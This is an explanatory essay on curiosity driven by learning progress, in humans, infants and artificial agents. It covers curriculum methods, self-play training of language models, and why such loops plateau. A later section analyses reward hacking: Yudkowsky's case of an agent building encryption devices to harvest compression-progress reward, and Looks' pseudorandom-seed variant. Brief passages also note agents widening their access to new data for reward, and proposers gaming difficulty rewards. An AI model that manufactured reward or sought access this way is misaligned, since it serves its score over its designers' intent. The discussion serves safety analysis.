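Adults and infants both tend to leave an activity sooner when they are learning less from it. The effect is modest, though, and competes with the effects of novelty and difficulty. Adults also spend a good deal of time on things they can't learn.

### Four families of monsters

The most direct test in adults comes from Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They recruited 400 people online, dropped 18 who kept giving the same answer, and analysed the other 382. On each turn, a participant chose one of four families of monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The families differed in how hard they were to learn:

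- **Easy:** the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the food.
- **Medium:** the monsters differed in two features, but only one of them mattered.
- **Hard:** the food depended on a combination of two features.
- **Random:** the food changed at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants had 250 turns to use as they liked. Everyone received $1 regardless of their score. The experimenters told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

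| Family | Share of turns, no goal | Share of turns, expecting a test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hard | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People who expected a test therefore spent about 92 of their 250 turns on the family that nobody could learn. Those with no goal spent about 59, close to the 62 or 63 expected from random choice. Ten and colleagues report these shares of turns but not how many people kept going back to that family.

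The people expecting a test had a good reason to persist, since they didn't know that one family was random. But of the 186 people with no goal, the 52 who mastered all three learnable families also favoured the hard and random ones. Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered once someone got 13 out of 15 guesses right. Once these 52 people had mastered the other three, the random family was the only one they still got wrong.

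### How much does progress explain?

To find out what drove these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's turns:

interest in a family = a × recent success rate + b × recent progress.

The success rate is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the success rates in the first 10 and the last 9 of those turns. In the model, people are more likely to choose a family the more it interests them, and the weights a and b can differ from person to person.

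Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, the model with both predictors fitted better than models with only one for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of those with no goal. But the gain was small. The published scores imply that the full model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 38%, compared with about 36% for the next-best model for each person and 25% for random guessing.

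The weights also varied widely between people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on success was 0.26 for people with no goal, who leaned towards easier families, and −0.23 for people expecting a test, who leaned towards harder ones. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the first group and 0.06 in the second, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in both. Many people must therefore have had a negative weight on progress, meaning they avoided families where their performance was changing. So the better fit is evidence that changes in performance influenced people's choices, but not that most people sought them out.

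People who sought progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared people whose choices depended mainly on progress with people who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. All three learnable families were mastered by 64% of the progress-driven group and 35% of the error-driven group. After about 80 turns, the error-driven group increasingly chose the random family over the hard one, while the progress-driven group didn't. This result inspired Learning Progress Monitoring, the neural-network method described earlier. But the groups were based on people's own choices rather than assigned at random, so some other difference, such as how quickly they learned, could have contributed.

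Absolute progress also rewards chance fluctuations, as it did for the robot in the noisy region. Someone guessing at the random family scores about 0.14 on average by chance alone, while a real improvement from 60% to 80% scores 0.20. The model can therefore wrongly attribute some of the time people spent on the random family to an interest in progress.

*Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) tested other definitions on 159 of the people with no goal. It compared 16 models built from success, uncertainty and recent changes in each. The model that most often performed best combined success with recent changes in both success and uncertainty. Models with a single predictor could reproduce a preference for the easy family, but not the behaviour of the 30 best learners, who spent more time on harder families. This supports the idea that progress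 is one influence among several, but it isn't an independent replication because it uses the same data.

### When adults move on

In an earlier experiment, adults chose freely among 64 games and rated how much they were improving, but their ratings didn't predict what they played next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) suspected that people are poor judges of their own progress, so in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* they estimated it from behaviour instead.

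The 55 participants guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a long hedge. They could switch between three characters at any time. One character's positions were widely scattered around a fairly stable centre. Another stayed close to its centre, but the centre often moved. The third was in between, both in how widely its positions were scattered and in how stable its centre was. Participants received no reward for correct guesses.

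People were more likely to switch when their progress was low. An increase in progress of one standard deviation reduced the rate of switching by about 12%. When they chose the next character, novelty mattered more than expected progress. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

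Poli and colleagues measured progress as the previous prediction error minus the current one, so a single lucky guess counted as progress. People may have stayed because they had just done well rather than because they were improving. The analysis of switching took novelty and time into account, but not the size of the latest error, so it can't rule this out.

The two teams also treat a decline in performance differently. Poli and colleagues count it as negative progress, while Ten and colleagues take the absolute value of the change, so a decline also counts as progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) favour the absolute version because of results from machine learning. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the possible meanings of progress.

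People may also make progress that their scores don't show. A cook whose soufflés keep collapsing may still be ruling out causes. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with 175 people who repeatedly chose their own goals. They argue that people can estimate this hidden progress from what they know about their actions and surroundings. If so, people may have good reason to persist when their scores stop rising.

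### Infants who look away

Infants can't choose between games, but they can stop looking. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) followed up an experiment with 8-month-olds that Poli and three other researchers published in 2020. In the 2020 experiment, a shape appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of four places. Within a sequence of up to 15 trials, it reappeared in the same place 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The sequence ended early if the infant looked away for more than a second.

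The researchers measured progress as the information gain that each reappearance would give an ideal learner who had seen the same events. At first, each of the four places has a probability of 25%. If the first reappearance raises one probability to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, the gain is about 0.08 bits.

Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or overall predictability did. They looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when there was little left. However, the gains were calculated for the ideal learner, and the infants may have learned more slowly or noticed a different pattern.

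The follow-up combined 50 infants from the original experiment with 40 who did the same task for a later study. Looking time again increased with information gain, which is encouraging but only partly independent of the first result. De Boer and colleagues then gave 60 of the children an intelligence test at age three and a half. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely as infants tended to score higher. This link needs a further test because the analysis departed from the preregistered plan in three ways, including the measure of looking.

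### Progress or middling difficulty?

An older explanation is that infants prefer things that are neither too simple nor too complex. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) tested 7- and 8-month-olds in two experiments. In the first, 42 infants watched a box that repeatedly opened to show either a toy or nothing. In the second, 30 watched toys pop up from three boxes. The paper defined an event's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability, which a statistical model estimated from the events before it.

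Infants were most likely to look away from very predictable and very surprising events. In the first experiment, they were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, or an event with a probability of about 42%. The effect was small and barely statistically significant in that experiment, but much larger in the second. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (2022) found a similar pattern in monkeys, whose gaze moved fastest to events of intermediate surprise.

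These results don't contradict the progress account. People often improve fastest at tasks of middling difficulty, so seeking progress and preferring middling difficulty would usually lead them to choose the same tasks. To separate the two, an experimenter needs tasks that are equally difficult now but differ in how fast people are improving at them. Suppose someone guesses correctly 70% of the time in each of two games. In the first, their success rate has risen from 50%. In the second, they have always guessed heads on a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who prefers middling difficulty would have no reason to choose between the games, while someone who seeks progress would prefer the first.

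The infant task can separate the two in a similar way. Once an infant has learned a sequence in which the shape appears in one place 60% of the time, there is almost no information left to gain, but surprise still averages about 1.6 bits per trial because the shape keeps appearing elsewhere. An infant who wanted progress would look away, while one who wanted moderate surprise could keep watching. The strong effect of information gain in the 2020 experiment therefore supports the progress explanation. A fair comparison must also allow surprise to have a U-shaped effect, as Kidd and colleagues found, because a straight line would miss a preference for moderate surprise.

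A shift in preference over time is weaker evidence. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reports that people turn to more complex patterns as they gain experience. Someone seeking progress would do this, but so would someone who always preferred material slightly harder than what they already knew.

### Leaving while there is still progress to make

People may also leave a task that is still teaching them something. Some accounts treat the feeling of boredom as a signal of *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever else a person could be doing. Suppose a student is steadily improving at chess puzzles when friends invite her out. On these accounts, the puzzles may now bore her even though she is improving as fast as before, because the alternative has become better.

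Leaving early alone doesn't establish this account, since the curious robots would also drop an activity for one that offered more progress. The two explanations predict different behavior when the alternative is attractive but teaches nothing, such as a meal or a payment. To test this, an experimenter could keep progress on the task constant and vary how attractive the alternative is. The experiments with monsters and hidden characters didn't do this, since the only alternatives were other families or characters.

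*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the time and effort people expect to spend on finding an answer don't affect how curious they are about it. They can affect whether people look for the answer, though, so researchers can't assume that someone who leaves a task has lost interest in it.

The same caution applies to the claim that a progress drive eventually runs out. The monster game took less than an hour, and participants had to play all 250 turns, so those who had mastered every learnable family still had to choose one. The infants could look away, but a new sequence began as soon as they looked back. These experiments can show that progress influences what people do next, but not what they would do with nothing left to learn. Following people for decades wouldn't answer that question either, because people also get tired, need money and enjoy company, and any of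 these could end their exploration or keep it going after progress had stopped.

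## After mastering one domain, does the agent stop or widen its range?

Artificial agents don't get tired or need money, so experimenters can keep training one until it has little left to learn. Whether it can then widen its range depends on where its tasks come from. An agent with a fixed list of tasks eventually learns all it can from them, and further practice brings no improvement. An agent that makes its own tasks could in principle keep widening its range, but in many recent experiments with language models, improvement levelled off within a few rounds of training.

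### Working through a fixed list

Programs that choose tasks by progress mostly work like SAGG-RIAC. They have the agent practice more on tasks where its success rate is changing, and they choose some tasks at random.

Suppose four tasks have progress scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0. The program chooses at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to the scores, so the tasks get 65%, 25%, 5% and 5% of the practice. When the agent has nearly mastered the first two tasks and their scores have fallen to 0.003 and 0.001, the shares stay the same because they depend only on the ratio between the scores. Once every score is exactly zero, the program needs another rule, such as choosing at random. The agent therefore keeps practising as much as before, even though it has less and less to gain.

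*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used a single policy to pursue several kinds of goal with a robot, and chose among them by learning progress. The robot moved on to more complex goals as it mastered the simpler ones. It also went back to goals it was forgetting, because the program measured the absolute value of learning progress, which rises when performance drops as well as when it improves.

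The ALP-GMM method extends the idea to tasks that vary continuously, such as jumping over obstacles of any height. As *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer* (2020) describes it, the program first tries random tasks and records the absolute progress on each. It then sorts the recent tasks into clusters, picks a cluster with a probability proportional to its average progress, and draws the next task from it. It regularly recomputes the clusters and keeps a fixed share of random tasks throughout. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019), ALP-GMM consistently beat random selection and occasionally beat expert-designed curricula, even though a large share of the tasks were impossible.

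Kanitscheider and colleagues applied progress-based task selection to Minecraft in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). They told the agent which item to obtain and measured progress as the change in its probability of success. The agent also received a bonus for collecting items that it couldn't yet obtain reliably. With progress-based selection and the bonus, it did far better than agents that practised all items equally. The bonus probably helped because a success rate stuck at zero shows no progress, even if the agent could learn to obtain the item.

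### Progress over thousands of goals

Keeping a separate record for each task becomes impractical when there are many tasks. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on a small language model 25,000 goals in a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and most of the game's roughly 20 million combinations are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants first. Of the 25,000 goals, about 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 only required picking something up, 800 involved growing plants, 175 involved herbivores and 25 involved carnivores.

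Training lasted 500,000 episodes, so an agent that chose goals uniformly would try each one only about 20 times, too few to follow a changing success rate closely. Regular tests on every goal would give better estimates, but Gaven and colleagues found that they required too much computation.

Instead, they trained a second version of the language model to read a goal and predict how likely the agent is to achieve it. This predictor learns from the agent's most recent successes and failures. The program also stores older versions of the predictor, and a goal's progress score is the absolute difference between the current version's prediction and an older version's. The predictor learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so when the agent succeeds in growing one plant, the predicted success rate also rises for other plants, including those the agent has never tried to grow.

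Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other methods. One chose goals uniformly, one kept a separate record for each goal, and one kept records for five groups that the experimenters had defined, including a group for all the impossible goals. They trained eight agents with each method. Among the methods that didn't use the experimenters' groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal.

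The expert groups led to even faster learning because fewer random choices landed on impossible goals. With five groups, a random choice leads to an impossible goal one time in five. MAGELLAN chooses at random from all the goals, so its random choices are impossible four times in five.

The predictor also worked fairly well on goals outside the training set. Its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate records, which contain no information about new goals. Its error for carnivores was much larger, at 0.30.

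In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals at different points in training. After 50,000 episodes, the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants but still couldn't raise animals. Its progress was zero on every goal, so progress scores couldn't be used to distinguish an animal goal it could learn from an impossible one. The agent with expert groups found new sources of progress first because it wasted fewer random choices. By 150,000 episodes, the agent was improving at raising carnivores, and MAGELLAN could use that progress to pick out the new carnivore goals. MAGELLAN then did about as well as the agent with expert groups.

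So the agent still had goals to learn when its progress was zero after 50,000 episodes, and it needed chance to start learning again. But even an agent that learned all of the roughly 5,000 possible goals would then have nothing left to learn in Little-Zoo, because only the experimenters can add goals.

### Searching for the simplest unsolved problem

An agent that invents its own tasks doesn't depend on such a list. Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a search over pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the program that solves tasks. The search accepts a pair only if three conditions hold:

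- The old solver can't solve the new task.
- The changed solver can.
- The changed solver still solves every task learned before.

Typical versions first try the pairs that require the least computing time and storage, given what the solver has already learned. They therefore search for the simplest problem that the solver cannot yet solve.

Suppose a solver can add two-digit numbers. If its method also works for three-digit numbers, three-digit addition doesn't count as a new task. Doubling a number might count if the solver can't do it yet, and learning it would take only a small change to the addition routine. Proving a difficult theorem would count too, but it would require a much larger change, so the search would reach it much later.

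Each solved task makes some other tasks easier, so the number of tasks within reach can grow as the agent solves them. No finite solver can solve every problem, so there is always another one to find. But if the solver's memory is fixed, it will eventually be unable to learn anything new without losing an old skill, which the third condition forbids.

A more practical difficulty is that a new, learnable task may not be worth learning. A solver could memorise the first thousand entries of a random table one at a time, and each entry would meet all three conditions. A robot that has learned to put a cup on a shelf could learn to put it one centimetre further left, then another centimetre, and make a little progress each time. Its list of skills would keep growing without its range widening much.

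*OMNI* (2023) tries to solve this problem with a language model trained on large amounts of human writing. The model chooses tasks that people would find interesting from among those the agent can learn. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses language models to write new tasks and the code for the environments in which the agent practises them. The model receives only a small batch of related tasks when it writes a new one, because the whole archive wouldn't fit into its input. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive to judge whether it is interestingly new.

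Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice but doubt that it always will. A task that would teach a person something may teach an artificial agent nothing, because the two learn differently and have different knowledge. They add that language models have no special access to what they could still learn to compress. A judge trained on human writing might also be a poor guide in fields that people haven't explored.

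### Paying for difficulty instead of progress

In recent work on language models, the agent often consists of a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model for both roles and gave it no problems written by people. The proposer builds problems from short programs, their inputs and their outputs. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third, such as the input that would produce a given output. A Python interpreter runs the code to confirm that the problem is valid and to check the answer.

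Zhao and colleagues want to reward the proposer for how much the solver is expected to improve by training on a task, but they use the solver's present success rate instead, which is easier to measure. The solver tries each task several times, and the proposer's reward is

0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − success rate otherwise.

R-Zero, another self-play method from 2025, uses a different formula that gives the highest reward when the solver's success rate is one half. Here are both rewards for a task that the solver attempts eight times, leaving out R-Zero's penalty for repetitive questions.

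| Successes out of 8 | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward that peaks at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although they describe the reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. In both versions, the reward fades once the solver has mastered a task, as a progress reward does, so the proposer has to find something harder.

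However, a success rate doesn't measure progress. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of eight letters comes out, and is right one time in eight on average. Over many sets of eight attempts, the proposer would earn an average of 0.53 for this task, slightly more than the 0.50 for a task that the solver gets right half the time. If the solver never learns to follow the scrambling, the reward never fades, and the task works like a noisy TV.

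The method nevertheless raised the average scores of three coding models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on code.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined whether self-play training gives a model new abilities. They varied how many attempts the original and trained models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the originals did slightly better when given many, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

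The proposer produced harder questions over time, so increasingly difficult tasks don't guarantee a wider range of abilities. Chae and colleagues also tried the reward that peaks at one half. This lowered final accuracy by 2%, so the exact form of the difficulty reward doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

They also argue that this kind of training can't produce solutions that the original model gives zero probability. In practice, language models give almost any answer some tiny probability, so the argument doesn't show how much a model could gain by making very rare solutions common.

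### Do the loops keep improving?

Many self-play systems, in which a proposer sets problems for a solver, don't keep widening their range. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that the solver commonly improves quickly at first, but after a few rounds the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), agents that learned to use a search engine peaked within about 50 training steps in a round, and rounds after the second brought little or no improvement. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the proposer's problems stop becoming more diverse at about the time the solver usually stops improving. Common measures of variety in wording don't reveal this, presumably because the proposer can ask the same kind of question in different words.

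Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran six methods for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters, and in every case accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. Here are their results for R-Zero on 500 mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
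|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After round 4, the model continued to practise but became less accurate and found fewer ways to solve each problem. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one, so the solver can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also looked for an early sign of the decline. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for the model to predict. This difference reached zero in round 3 of the R-Zero run, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak.

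They call the difference "learnable information gain", but it compares old and new data using a single model, so it doesn't measure learning progress. It shows whether the loop is still producing unfamiliar text, and random characters would also score highly. It can still help detect when there is nothing left to learn, because a loop that only repeats itself produces nothing new.

Wang and colleagues also used the measure to decide when to stop training, ending it once the value had stayed below a tenth of its initial level for two rounds in a row. This is an absolute choice, and it raised the average accuracy of the six methods from 39.0% with continued practice to 46.3%, within a point of what the best possible stopping times would have given.

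### What keeps a loop going

New material from outside can restart improvement. When Wang and colleagues added external problems to their training method after the stopping point, its average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to reason about geographical images. The model approached its limit after six rounds on a fixed dataset, but it continued to improve when the experimenters doubled the accumulated data at each stage, which suggests that the limit came mainly from the data.

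Better checks can also help. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on the proposer's tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, and none of the rewards kept it stable without the filter. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, a proposer with access to correct answers made matters worse, because its clean tasks let the solver settle fastest on answers that were consistent but wrong.

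*J-Zero* (2026) deals with tasks that require a judge to rate the answers. If the judge never learns, its ability limits the solver's. Training the judge alongside the other two roles kept the solver improving after competing methods had levelled off. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models on images as well as text, and its average accuracy was also still rising after five rounds, when it reached 56.6%. But five rounds is a short test, since *RemoteZero* took six to approach its limit.

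Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a much longer experiment of about 200 rounds. Their solver had to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote a related but simpler problem. Its reward combined two scores:

- The difficulty score was 1 − success rate, but zero if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.
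- The quality score came from a third copy of the language model, called the Guide, which rated how clear the problem was and how relevant to the unsolved theorem.

The program multiplied the two, so a problem had to do well on both.

Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted problems. More than 80% of them asked for a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The solver proved many more of the proposer's problems than it did with the Guide, but fewer of the original theorems. This is an experimental example of pointless variation, because the tasks were new and solvable and the proposer earned its reward, but practising them didn't help with anything else.

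Bailey and colleagues also tried a proposer that never learned. It worked at first, but the number of useful problems fell as the solver mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. A task generator that doesn't change therefore becomes less useful as the solver improves, much like a fixed list, even if it never repeats a problem.

The full method solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It also beat parallel sampling, which makes many attempts at each theorem. This is better evidence for a wider range of abilities than the results of Chae and colleagues, although all the theorems come from one domain. After 6.3 million attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per theorem.

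Even so, Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would level off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The formula they fitted to the results always levels off, so it can't show that a ceiling exists. The estimate can also shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data they include, so the Guide's long-run advantage is uncertain.

In another experiment by the same team, the proposer's reward vanished while there was still much to learn. With a different training rule, the solver soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a problem. It therefore solved each problem either every time or never, and the proposer earned no reward in either case. The proposer stopped learning, and the solver did no better than it would have without a proposer.

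### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that helps to explain these results. A system is *open-ended* for a particular observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer has a model that tries to predict the things still to come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are:

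- **Novel:** for any fixed t, there is always a later item that is harder to predict. For every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnable:** seeing more items makes any later item easier to predict. If t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

An endless series of mathematics textbooks, each building on the ones before, would be both novel and learnable. It would be novel because someone who stopped after the third book would find the tenth hard and the hundredth harder. Reading the first nine books instead of only three would make the tenth easier, so the series would also be learnable.

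Television static is not open-ended, because the observer eventually learns the odds for each pixel and then finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise may stay novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues mostly have a human observer in mind, but the definition allows any observer, including the agent itself. In a world like the series of textbooks, an agent driven by progress can keep widening its range if it can find the next book and has room to remember the earlier ones. It will stop improving if the series ends or if its task generator keeps producing variations of the same task. It will also stop if it forgets the early books, even if there are many more to read.

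The drive can continue even in a world that is neither novel nor learnable under the definition. Imagine that Schmidhuber's red boxes never run out, and the learnable patterns in them are unrelated and equally complex. Later boxes are then no harder to predict than earlier ones, and experience with the earlier ones doesn't help. An agent could still earn reward for learning progress forever, so a steady reward is not evidence that its abilities are building on one another.

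Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems by how long they remain open-ended. Their main example is AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program chose tasks the agent was likely to learn from, and the agent gradually acquired skills that also worked in environments it hadn't seen. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Enlarging either the neural network or the set of tasks let the agent handle more environments, so the limit came from both the agent and the world. POET, which creates new terrains along with agents that can cross them, will also level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe.

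### Wider skill and wider access

An agent can widen its range by becoming more skilled with the actions and information it already has, or by gaining access to new places, data or tools. The agent in Little-Zoo used the same eight actions throughout as it progressed from picking up objects to raising carnivores, so only its skill increased. AlphaGo taught itself new strategies for the board game Go and became better than the best human players without ever acting outside the game. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for human observers, but also narrow.

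The learner gained access to new material in *RemoteZero*, where the experimenters supplied more data, and in the runs where Wang and colleagues added external problems. In both cases, people decided when to add material and what to add. These experiments show that new material can help a stalled learner improve again, but they don't show that the learner would seek it out.

Some agents can reach new material through their own actions, as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge did when it entered a new region. An agent that can search the internet has far more material available, and people keep adding to it. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues suggest the internet as an environment for open-ended learning. If such an agent stopped making progress on its current tasks, it could make more on a new website without first becoming more skilled.

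A progress reward counts both kinds of widening in the same way. If an agent expects 0.02 from practising with its present tools and 0.20 from opening a new database, the expected reward is higher for the database, regardless of what else opening it would let the agent do. To act on this, the agent needs an action that opens the database and a way to predict the progress it would make there. MAGELLAN's predictor can predict progress on goals that resemble ones the agent has practised. It had much less information to use when all its scores were zero, which is when an agent would have most to gain from trying somewhere new.

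## Can an agent manufacture its own learning progress?

A robot that learns to put a cup one centimetre further to the left each time makes its own progress, but it gets little reward for each step. A more capable agent might find a much larger source of reward. Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the audience. In *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry for the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would instead build devices that generate a secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the key.

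The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, confirms that Schmidhuber explained art and science as compression, but presents the theory mainly as an account of the human mind. Schmidhuber's 2009 paper on the subject explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

### A million ones and a key

Suppose a device encrypts a million 1s with a key of 128 random bits. The encrypted stream looks random, so the agent has to store all million bits. Then the device displays the key, and the agent can replace the stream with a note that it is a million 1s encrypted with this cipher and this key. If the note takes 172 bits plus 128 for the key, the record shrinks to 300 bits. The agent also has to store the program for the cipher, say 5,000 bits, but only once.

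| Device | Bits with the old compressor | Bits with the new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (cipher not yet stored) | 1,000,128 | 5,300 | 994,828 |
| Second | 1,000,128 | 300 | 999,828 |
| Hundredth | 1,000,128 | 300 | 999,828 |

The old compressor has to encode the key too, because both compressors must be tested on the same history.

The lamp that repeated red, blue, red, green stopped giving reward once the agent knew the rule. These devices keep giving reward because each one has a new key, and knowing ninety-nine keys doesn't help the agent decrypt the hundredth stream. After a hundred devices, the agent has received almost 100 million bits of reward but has learned only one cipher and a hundred random keys.

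In the long run, hardly anything could give the agent more reward, because it can't save more bits than it has recorded, and each device after the first saves 99.97% of them. This works only if the agent doesn't know the key in advance. If it had chosen the key itself, the key would be in its stored history and the stream would be compressible from the start. Yudkowsky's devices therefore generate their secrets internally.

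Yudkowsky uses *unforeseen maximum* to mean an option that scores higher on an AI's goal than anything the designer thought of, but is much worse by the designer's standards. He suggests that designers miss such options because they look for normal options with good results. The problem may also stay hidden while an AI is too weak to carry out the bad option. For example, the robot dog on the play mat couldn't have built an encryption device.

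### Why the trick needs a limited computer

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a very similar case and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that expands a short seed into a long random-looking sequence, in this case from n bits to 2ⁿ bits. An agent with limited computing power that doesn't know the seed has to store the whole sequence. When it gets the seed, it can store just the seed and the generator's program, which saves nearly 2ⁿ bits. Larger seeds bring larger rewards, but Looks remarks that most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

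The two examples are closely related, because many ciphers combine the data with a pseudorandom stream generated from the key. If the data are all 1s, the output is that stream with every bit flipped.

In both cases, the record had a short description all along. A compressor with unlimited time could have found the 300-bit description of the encrypted stream by trying every key. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a computer that tested a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

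Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Cryptographers rely on such generators, although no one has proved that they exist.

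An agent rewarded for information gain would get far less reward from the devices. If all keys are equally likely, their entropy is 128 bits, so the expected gain from learning one is at most 128 bits. An ideal agent could work out the key without the display. If it knew that the stream consisted of encrypted 1s, each bit would rule out about half of the remaining keys. After slightly more than 128 bits, it would almost certainly know the key and would learn nothing from the rest of the stream.

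Such an agent could still gain 128 bits from each new key if it treated every key as an unknown fact about the world, but it would gain nothing if it treated the keys as chance events with known odds, like the pixels of static.

### Would a charge for computation help?

Looks shows that the reward disappears if running time isn't counted. Before it sees the seed, the agent can use a compressor that stores a short piece of the sequence, tries every seed until one reproduces that piece, and then generates the rest. Seeing the seed therefore wouldn't help it compress the sequence any further.

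Looks also considers the score that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and concludes that the seed is then worth at most about log n bits. Both compressors store about n bits, one a piece of the sequence and the other the seed. Testing all 2ⁿ seeds adds about n + log n bits for time, but writing out 2ⁿ bits adds about n even when the seed is known. Yudkowsky's stream is far shorter than 2¹²⁸ bits, so writing it out takes much less time than searching for the key. The key would therefore be worth a little over 100 bits, tiny compared with nearly a million.

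But these calculations assume that the agent's compressor can search through every seed. In Schmidhuber's framework, the agent has to run each compressor on its history to calculate the reward, and no real computer could finish this search. Looks acknowledges that compression progress is intended for agents too limited to do it. The best code these agents have for the encrypted stream is the stream itself, so they still earn almost the full million bits. The logarithmic penalty for decrypting it afterwards is only about 23 bits if decryption takes 10 million steps.

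A designer could instead penalise the agent in proportion to the amount of computation it uses. But an ordinary computer can encrypt a million bits in a small fraction of a second, while scientific discoveries may take years of work. A penalty large enough to outweigh the reward from the devices would probably outweigh the reward from most science too. Schmidhuber expects his agents to lose interest in data that take more work to make compressible than other data do, and this preference would favour the devices.

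### Could the agent get bored with the trick?

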